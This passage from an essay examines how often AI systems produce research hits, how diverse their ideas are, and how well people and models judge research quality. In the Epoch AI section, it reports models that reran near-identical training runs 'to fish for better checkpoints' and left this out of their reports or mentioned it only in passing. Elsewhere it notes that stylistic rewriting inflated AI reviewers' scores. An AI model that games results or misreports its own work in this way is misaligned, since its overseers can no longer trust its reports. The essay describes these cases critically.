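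The scores allow a rough estimate of relative hit ratios. Reviewers' overall scores for the experts' projects had a standard deviation of about 1.6, and the AI projects averaged about 0.6 lower. If a hit is a project good enough to rank in the top 5 per cent of the experts' projects, and the AI projects are equally spread out, about 2 per cent of the AI projects would be hits. The true figure could be lower, because disagreement between reviewers widens the spread and makes the gap look relatively small, or higher, because the gap may be partly due to chance.

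An operator could easily make up for a 2 per cent hit ratio by making more attempts if each one took little work. In this study, only the ideas took little work to produce, and each attempt still took a person 100 hours.

### Four thousand ideas, two hundred distinct ones

The 2024 system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic. To find repeats, Si and colleagues converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar it was to every earlier idea. They discarded any idea with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical, which left only about 200 of the 4,000. The prompt had included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid repeating them. The share of new ideas in each batch still kept falling, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off.

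By this measure, the effective number of attempts was about 200. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 200 independent ideas is 2.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.6 for the best of 4,000. The number of different hits falls much more, by a factor of 20. The estimate of 200 depends on the cut-off, which Si and colleagues chose by inspecting pairs of ideas.

Newer models can produce much more varied research if they get the right instructions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared research proposals written by groups of AI agents with papers that people published between January and August 2026. They covered four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers. The agents could search the literature up to the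 end of 2025 and usually wrote proposals in sets of 300. The six models tested wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all.

A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then compared each summary with its nearest neighbours. A set's idea diversity is the proportion of entries that no neighbour shares, so a set of identical proposals would score zero. Headings under which human papers rarely match get extra weight.

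The human papers scored between 84 and 88 per cent. Agents using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored between 13 and 19 per cent when they were given only a research area. Giving each agent a topic, and letting later agents see earlier proposals, raised this to between 52 and 63 per cent. Agents using another model, K2 Horizon, scored between 77 and 83 per cent with assigned topics alone. The comparison probably favours the AI, because each human paper could overlap with a thousand or more others, while each proposal could overlap with only 299.

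Much of the repetition therefore comes from giving every agent the same vague assignment, which an operator can fix. Mixing models may help less, since Zhong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ideas from different models were also very similar.

### How often AI and human ideas coincide

IdeaTaste also measures how closely the agents' choices match those of human researchers. Citation matching compares two documents' reference lists by dividing the number of works both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. Two papers with 30 references each and 10 in common score 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. Zhong and colleagues find the closest human paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each human paper, then combine the two averages. A set of proposals needs to do well on both averages, so it can't get a high score by imitating one small part of the field.

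Idea matching is the share of elements in the human papers that also appear in a similar proposal, again with extra weight for rarer kinds of agreement. The baseline is how well the human papers matched one another, which was 16 to 21 per cent on citations and 11 to 14 per cent on ideas. On average, the AI agents reached about 26 per cent of that human level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas.

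The agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same solutions. For example, some large models have many specialised parts that take time to move in and out of memory. In one human paper, researchers retrained the component that chooses between the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI agent working on the same problem proposed leaving the model unchanged and trying to predict which parts it would need next.

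Three hundred proposals can't cover thousands of papers, so Zhong and colleagues made some sets 3.8 to 17 times larger, to match the number of human papers. Matching rose slowly as the sets grew, then levelled off well below the human level.

In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026; a different Si) tested whether an agent could arrive at the ideas in 152 papers selected for oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the works that each paper built on and a broad direction, such as "LLM Reasoning", and proposed ideas. A language model then scored each idea against a checklist of elements from the paper's actual idea, giving 1 for each element present, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss.

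The agent's closest idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average, compared with 0.15 across all its ideas. Even the closest ideas fully matched only 12 per cent of the checklist items about method, but 42 per cent of those about the problem. The agent did better on later stages, for which it received the real paper's earlier decisions, scoring 0.36 for designing experiments to test the human idea and 0.65 for writing up the human findings.

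GPT-6 Astra classified 78.4 per cent of the agent's ideas as combining elements of the papers the agent had been given. People who checked a sample of 20 found this pattern in 17 of the agent's ideas and in none of the corresponding human ones. Simonton thinks all new ideas arise from combining old ones, so the pattern isn't a fault in itself. But scientists can also draw on what they learned elsewhere, so they have more possible combinations. The task may have exaggerated the difference, because giving an agent a set of papers encourages it to combine them.

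### Different ideas and worse ideas

A low matching score does not show that the AI's ideas are bad, because a brilliant proposal that no human had thought of would score close to zero, while a dull one that dozens of people were already pursuing would score well. The study of ICLR papers also lacks a human comparison. Another expert given the same references and broad direction would probably have missed most of the original authors' decisions too.

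In Zhong and colleagues' results, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but human reviewers gave it the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but got the highest rating of the six, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

Those ratings come from eleven reviewers who assessed 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals averaged 38.5 overall. They trailed the human papers by 4 points on presentation and by 20 on expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart had the lowest expected success, at 47, compared with 54 for those that matched a human paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

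That is probably right for these models, but originality doesn't seem to be the cause. Human papers that matched no proposal had slightly higher expected success than those that did (72 compared with 69). The comparison also favours the human papers, because people had already carried out those ideas and decided that the results were worth publishing, while the proposals were untested. The reviewers guessed that 86 per cent of the proposals came from an AI, compared with 39 per cent of the human papers, so the test was only partly blind. None of the six models was among the strongest available in November 2026, so their scores may understate what the best systems can do.

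### Whole projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents take a research question all the way to a finished paper. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tables of data can detect that new data differ from what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

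They rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than trying a different approach.

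These failures came partly from poor selection, because the agents discarded reasonable hypotheses on weak evidence. If an agent tends to discard its best ideas, its finished papers will have a lower hit ratio than if it had not filtered its ideas.

The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. The small number of projects is a bigger problem, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults.

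*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried to measure how much of a human discovery an AI could equal. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper.

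On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training, and Epoch AI credited it with 15 per cent after correcting for that. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. People therefore had to check every claim.

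Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so both having a good idea and carrying it out were difficult.

However, SDPO was a hit, and Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably also fail to invent something as good, but nobody measured how many would. The 15 per cent is the size of one system's improvement, not how often the system would succeed in a hundred tries.

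Results can also vary a lot between tries. *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of research tasks based on published papers, reports that in one run an agent beat the solution from a paper highlighted by a leading conference, but that agents achieved such results unreliably. ResearchGym scores results automatically, so a high-volume operator could pick out these rare successes.

AI may contribute substantially to research when people direct it, even if agents working alone produce weak results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a November report on Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This estimate covers people and AI together, so it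 can't provide a hit ratio for the AI alone.

### AI papers in competition with human ones

A much larger batch of complete AI papers comes from the Social Catalyst Lab's Project APE, which uses AI agents to write studies of economic policies from public data. The system's description, *Project APE*, reports that the papers compete in a tournament against articles from two leading economics journals. One of Google's Gemini models judges two papers at a time, without being told which is the AI's, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed.

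In February 2026, the AI papers were winning 3.5 per cent of their matches against human papers, according to *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* counts 651 AI papers and describes them as free of human guidance. But the February article quotes the project's leader as saying each paper needed at least some human input at the start, and the project's files include a human choice of policy area.

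The win rate doesn't show what share of the AI papers are hits, because every paper might win one match in 28, or a few might win most of theirs. The papers they were matched against were also hits already, since they were published in journals that reject most submissions.

Suppose quality is normally distributed, AI papers vary in quality as much as published ones, and the judge is always right. A win rate of 3.5 per cent then puts the average AI paper about 2.6 standard deviations below the average published one, but the best of 651 independent AI papers should still be about half a standard deviation above the published average. This estimate is probably too optimistic. A judge's random mistakes push the win rate towards 50 per cent, which makes the gap look smaller than it is, and 651 papers from one system probably amount to fewer than 651 independent attempts.

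Conferences have accepted a few AI-written papers, but developers don't have to disclose how many attempts failed, as with the famous proofs. Kirgis and colleagues mention Zochi, an AI system that had a paper accepted by a leading language-research conference in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript.

Two projects do give a number of attempts. The developers of another system, AI Scientist-v2, submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper automatically. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper accepted by Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors.

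| Project | Attempts | Hits | Standard for a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 submitted | 1 | Score high enough for a conference workshop |
| Trehan and Chopra | 4 started | 1 | Acceptance by a conference for AI authors |
| Kirgis and colleagues, main runs | 2 started | 0 | Original authors' verdict, by the standards of a top conference |

Averaging these ratios would be misleading because the standards are very different and the attempts start at different points. Three submitted papers could have been selected from many drafts, whereas Trehan and Chopra's four attempts include projects that never became papers.

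### What an AI version of ρ would require

None of these studies measures an AI equivalent of ρ, the average hit ratio in the equal odds baseline. The idea studies report average scores, IdeaTaste measures resemblance and variety, and the studies of whole projects cover too few attempts. To estimate the ratio, researchers would have to count every project one system started, judge them all by the same standard, and record which choices people made in each.

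Measuring a low ratio would be expensive. If 1 per cent of projects were hits, 300 projects would produce three on average, with a 5 per cent chance of none. With the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed, 300 projects could cost up to $900,000 in model use alone, and experts would then have to review 300 papers in depth.

The studies also don't show whether the hit ratio would hold steady as volume rises. A steady ratio is a surprising finding in people, but it can be almost automatic for an AI. If a model starts afresh with the same instructions each time, its ten-thousandth attempt has the same chance of success as its first. However, that ratio counts repeats as separate hits.

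The 2024 results suggest that the number of *different* hits per attempt falls as volume rises, at least for a model from that time working on a single topic. The IdeaTaste results suggest that assigning more topics should delay the fall, but the ratio could still drop if the operator runs out of good topics and moves on to worse ones. Better models could also raise the ratio, so comparing a small batch from one year with a large batch from the next would mix up the effect of volume with that of model quality.

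A cheaper experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could take the ideas from one model's large run, remove the duplicates, and have experts carry out random samples of the early and late ones. In short tests of creativity, people's later ideas tend to be better because people have used up the obvious ones. An AI's later ideas might improve for the same reason, or they might be stranger without being better.

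## How well people and AI pick out the good research

Research taste is hard to measure because there is no agreed list of good research. Studies instead measure how often judges agree with one another and how well their judgements predict later success, usually in citations. By either measure, human experts usually do better than chance, but they often struggle to choose between good candidates.

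### Two committees, the same papers

The NeurIPS conference has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

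Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a 2021 repeat of the experiment, in which two committees disagreed on 23 per cent of 882 papers. They would have disagreed on 35 per cent if both had accepted the same share of papers at random. Each committee again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The two committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 for talks or "spotlights" and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common, when random choice would have produced about one. In making these choices, the organisers considered how many people a paper would interest as well as its quality. Even so, Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, which would make rare hits harder to pick out.

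The experiments also put a rough upper limit on how accurately reviewers judge papers. In 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If the committees were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, each committee's scores would have a correlation of about 0.77, the square root of 0.59, with the papers' true quality. The true figure is lower if the committees shared some mistakes, such as overrating fashionable topics.

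A single reviewer is much less reliable. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.33 between two reviewers' scores for the same paper at the 2025 ICLR conference, which limits a reviewer's accuracy to about 0.57. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.16 at a smaller neuroscience conference where reviewers scored short abstracts, which limits accuracy to at most 0.40.

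Reviewing doesn't seem to have become much noisier as submissions have grown. *The Review Lottery*, by a different Huang (2026), used public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The estimates stayed between 20 and 25 per cent, with no robust trend, while submissions grew 24-fold. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment, and the data end before most of the recent surge in AI-assisted papers.

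### Do high scores predict citations?

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so several studies compare scores with later citations. Besides the conference studies, the table draws on *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) and *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016). The NIH is the main US funder of medical research.

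| What reviewers scored | Number | Correlation with citations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 papers, accepted and not accepted | 126 | 0.57 | Huang and Zhou |
| ICLR papers from 2018 to 2023, accepted only | 4,920 | 0.15 | *Automatic Evaluation Metrics* |
| NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023, accepted only | 7,801 | about 0.09 | *Automatic Evaluation Metrics* |
| NeurIPS 2014 papers, accepted | 414 | 0.05 | Cortes and Lawrence |
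| NeurIPS 2014 papers, rejected | 680 | 0.22 | Cortes and Lawrence |
| NIH grants with scores in the top fifth | 102,740 | 0.09 | Fang and colleagues |

The figures vary so much partly because the studies cover different ranges of quality. Suppose scores correlate at 0.4 with citations across all submissions, and a conference accepts the top quarter by score. Among the accepted papers, which all have fairly high scores, the correlation would be about 0.21. By the same arithmetic, the 0.15 for accepted ICLR papers would correspond to about 0.3 across all submissions, and the 0.05 for NeurIPS 2014 to about 0.1.

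The 0.57 is probably too high for the opposite reason. Huang and Zhou included similar numbers of papers at most score levels, so very good and very bad papers were more common than in a normal year. They also had to leave out papers with no citations. Acceptance itself may bring a paper readers, which would make reviewers seem better at prediction than they were.

Grant reviewers have a harder task because they judge work that nobody has done yet. Fang and colleagues found that 17 per cent of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score led to no citations. Reviewers do better over a wider range of scores. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises an earlier study of 130,000 NIH grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations. Reviewers seemed able to identify the top 2 per cent and the weak proposals, but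 could barely rank the ones in between.

Studies of funded grants can't show how rejected proposals would have turned out. In Hungary, for example, *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* reports almost no correlation between panel scores and later publications among 117 research groups, but all of them had won the competition. The panel may still have been good at eliminating weak applicants.

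Peer reviewers therefore seem better at rejecting weak work than at ranking good work. That makes them more useful for filtering a large batch of mostly poor AI research than for picking out the one exceptional paper. The most-cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 now has more citations than all but two of those it accepted that year.

Machine-learning authors predicted their papers' citations better than referees did, so peer review is an imperfect proxy for scientists' choices about their own research. But in a survey alongside the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

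### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE*, an August 2026 test by Baig, Joren and Benton, measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them were assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

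Going by their first scores, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 per cent of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, two judges whose scores have a correlation of r will put a random pair of candidates in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Agreement of 53 per cent corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09. The system generated 80 candidates for each question and filtered them with AI graders, so the proposals may have been too similar in quality to tell apart.

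Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only revised judgements in which the researcher expressed strong confidence. They then kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time on the final test of 92 pairs.

Filtering by confidence probably selects better judgements. *Paper Quality Assessment* found that the correlation between reviewers at ICLR in 2023 rose from 0.24 at low confidence to 0.49 at the highest level, which only 10 per cent of reviewers claimed. In TASTE, discussion alone didn't help, and agreement across all levels of confidence was 49 per cent afterwards. The 68 per cent figure comes from just 65 comparisons, so it could easily be several points too high or too low.

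Keeping only pairs with a large gap in scores raises agreement even if nobody's judgement improves, because it removes the close calls. For example, two judges whose scores correlate at 0.34 agree on 61 per cent of random pairs. If one of them scores two candidates at least two standard deviations apart, the other will prefer the same candidate about 75 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent in TASTE therefore describes clear cases. On an ordinary pair of these proposals, two researchers agreed about half the time.

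Nineteen AI models judged the same 92 clear cases. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the recorded preference 60 per cent of the time, and the rest scored within the range that guessing could produce. Even the 60 per cent is weak evidence of taste, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would typically score about the same.

Better evidence comes from giving Fable 5 more time to reason, which raised its score from 48 to 60 per cent. In a harder version, where it rated one proposal at a time, its score rose from 46 to 58 per cent. The published results cover models available by August 2026, so they don't include GPT-6 Astra or later versions of Fable.

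Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

Matching the researchers' judgements also doesn't show that a model is right, because nobody carried out the proposals. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and traced 17 per cent of disagreements to one person misreading a proposal. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, such as about how widely a technique would work. Discussion can correct a misreading, but researchers may have to do the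 experiment to find out whose expectation was right. A model that disagreed with the researchers on such a point would score lower even if it was correct.

### AI judges that rarely say no

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They selected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited their authors to assess AI-generated hypotheses. They gave 26 language models the puzzle and background from each author's paper, without the author's hypotheses. Each author then rated five of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

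Three AI systems rated hypotheses using the same instructions. None of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The AI ratings clustered just above the middle of the nine-point scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly widened the spread.

A correlation of 0.35 is low, but the scores of two human reviewers at ICLR correlated at only about 0.33. Nobody measured how well a second scientist would have predicted these authors' ratings. The AI judges did best on whether a hypothesis was true and did poorly on novelty. They also rated AI hypotheses as much more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the authors'. The scientists' ratings don't support that preference, and it would be a serious problem in a system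 where one AI filters another's ideas.

Clustered ratings often produce ties. Without ties, an operator could still take the highest scores, provided the order was right. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate 232 ICLR papers from their abstracts. It gave 87 of them the same top score, so an operator could not use the scores to choose the best 20. It also gave failing scores to only 4 per cent of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the acceptance threshold.

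Raising the threshold made the model's decisions more useful, because it ranked the papers better than its raw scores suggested. Averaging five ratings of each paper raised the correlation with reviewers' scores from 0.40 to 0.48. Ratings are cheap enough to repeat many times, but averaging removes only random errors, so a model that consistently overrates one kind of paper will still overrate it after averaging.

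On the 126 papers with citation data, human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with citations, compared with 0.38 for the best AI method, in which the model scored five papers together. The AI scores still predicted citations after Huang and Zhou controlled for the reviewers' scores, so they may reflect something the reviewers missed. If a larger sample shows the same result, combining human and AI scores would lead to better choices than using either alone.

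Bao and colleagues' results on variety are more encouraging for high-volume research. Older chat models proposed hypotheses that were similar to one another, but those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as diverse as the human authors' own. That looks much better than the result from a 2024 system, which produced only about 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000. But each model proposed only as many hypotheses per paper as the authors had, so the study doesn't show what would happen after thousands of attempts at the same puzzle.

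Only 0.8 per cent of papers by human authors proposed that an expected effect doesn't exist, and all the models proposed this far less often. A large batch of AI research could therefore miss almost all discoveries of this kind.

### Training a judge

General-purpose models may be poor judges partly because nobody has trained them for the job. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences and had it predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. In biology it was right 69 per cent of the time for novelty, 67 per cent for probability and 62 per cent for feasibility. General-purpose AI judges that compared the hypotheses directly were right between 53 and 61 per cent of the time.

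Bao and colleagues note that this is higher than the agreement between human reviewers, which was 61 per cent across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers were judging whole papers and had not been trained to predict one another's judgements. The result shows that scientists' preferences are partly predictable, but not that the model judges science better than they do.

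Training an AI judge to match scientists' preferences may also be a poor way to find rare hits. Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended much more on how likely it was to be true than on its novelty, and they preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. These preferences are sensible for someone who can pursue only a few projects. Someone who can easily run thousands can take more risks, and a judge trained on cautious choices might discard the unlikely ideas that make high volume worthwhile.

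In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on citations. From 2.1 million papers, they built 720,341 pairs from the same field and period in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A model read both titles and abstracts and received a reward if it picked the more cited paper.

The best trained model, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7 per cent of test pairs, up from 69.7 per cent before training. It had to pick the correct paper with the pair shown in either order, so random guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. It scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data. Training only on computer science also improved its accuracy in mathematics and physics, though by less.

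These scores can't be compared with the 60 per cent in TASTE, because finished papers with very different citation counts are easier to tell apart than proposals of similar quality, and an abstract usually reveals the results. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without special training, although it might have learned which of the older papers became famous.

Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. A panel of AI judges preferred the new model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. With an untrained judge as the teacher, the win rate was still 73 per cent, so the judge's training accounted for only part of the improvement. Nobody carried out the ideas, and in the earlier study where people did carry out AI ideas, the ideas' scores fell sharply once the projects were finished.

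### Are citations a fair target?

Most studies of the equal-odds rule in science use citations to identify hits, so a judge that predicts citations is predicting hits as those studies define them. Citations also reflect the opinions of many readers, while a review score reflects those of only a few.

But citations also measure things other than quality. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics* found that models given the titles and abstracts of two ICLR papers could predict which would be cited more about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for reviewers' scores. The models predicted more citations when the text included phrases that promised impressive results. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* describes earlier studies in which citations had weak or inconsistent links to expert ratings of quality. According to *Do funding applications where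 peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, scientists often say that their most-cited work isn't their best.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that important papers can take years to attract citations. The improvement from training was still about 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers were linked to the same academic or covered very similar topics, so the judge had learned more than which names and subjects are popular.

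A bigger problem arises when an AI produces papers to pass the judge, because it can write a confident abstract for any result. Huang and Zhou describe a test on 60 papers in which automated, mostly stylistic rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores without any new experiments. A judge may therefore be less accurate on a large batch of AI papers than on human papers, particularly if the AI had practised against that judge.

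### Predicting experiments

Experimental results are a firmer target than citations, because a judge's opinion of a method doesn't affect how well it works. Wen and colleagues tested models' predictions against experimental results in 2025. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with results on the same benchmark and trained models to predict which idea would score higher.

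*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reviews such work and concludes that models choose the better machine-learning solution more often than chance, but far from perfectly. For research ideas, the best predictors are models trained on past outcomes. A higher benchmark score doesn't make an idea important, so these models are better suited to choosing between methods than to choosing a research question.

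Models are gradually getting better at predicting experimental results. *TasteVal* (2026) reports their errors in forecasting the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same project. The average scaled error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Accurate predictions save money because a researcher can skip experiments with obvious results and use the computing time for uncertain ones.

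AI agents are not yet clearly good at choosing among their own ideas. In the tests for *rTaste* (2026), each agent read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments and selected one. The tests showed no evidence that the selected experiment was better than the first one the agent wrote.

### How much is good taste worth?

AI 2027, a forecast published in 2025, estimated that the best researchers at a leading AI company have about three times the research taste of the median researcher there. By this measure, one of the best researchers would make about as much progress with 100 experiments as the median researcher would with 300.

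There is little evidence for numbers like this. They come from forecasters' judgements, since nobody has given a large group of researchers the same resources and measured how much each discovered. A related model of AI progress assumes that research improves by a factor of about 3.7 for every three standard deviations of taste. Its supporters cite a survey with 12 responses as evidence that this is reasonable within the human range, but advise readers to treat it with great caution.

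The pattern may not continue beyond that range. By the same rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the human median would have ideas about 50 times as good, and there may not be any ideas that good to find. A single number may also be a poor description of taste, because a researcher can be good at choosing questions and bad at choosing experiments. Differences in what researchers achieve also reflect their skill, colleagues, computing budgets and luck. And if researchers agree on only 53 per cent of pairs of proposals, it is hard to identify which researchers have the best taste before their results are in.

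Even if the threefold estimate is right, its importance depends on the resources each project needs. Someone with median taste could match the best researcher by running three times as many projects of the same kind. That is easy when a project costs $20 and a program can check the result, but much harder when every project needs weeks on thousands of scarce chips, the situation that worries forecasters of AI progress.
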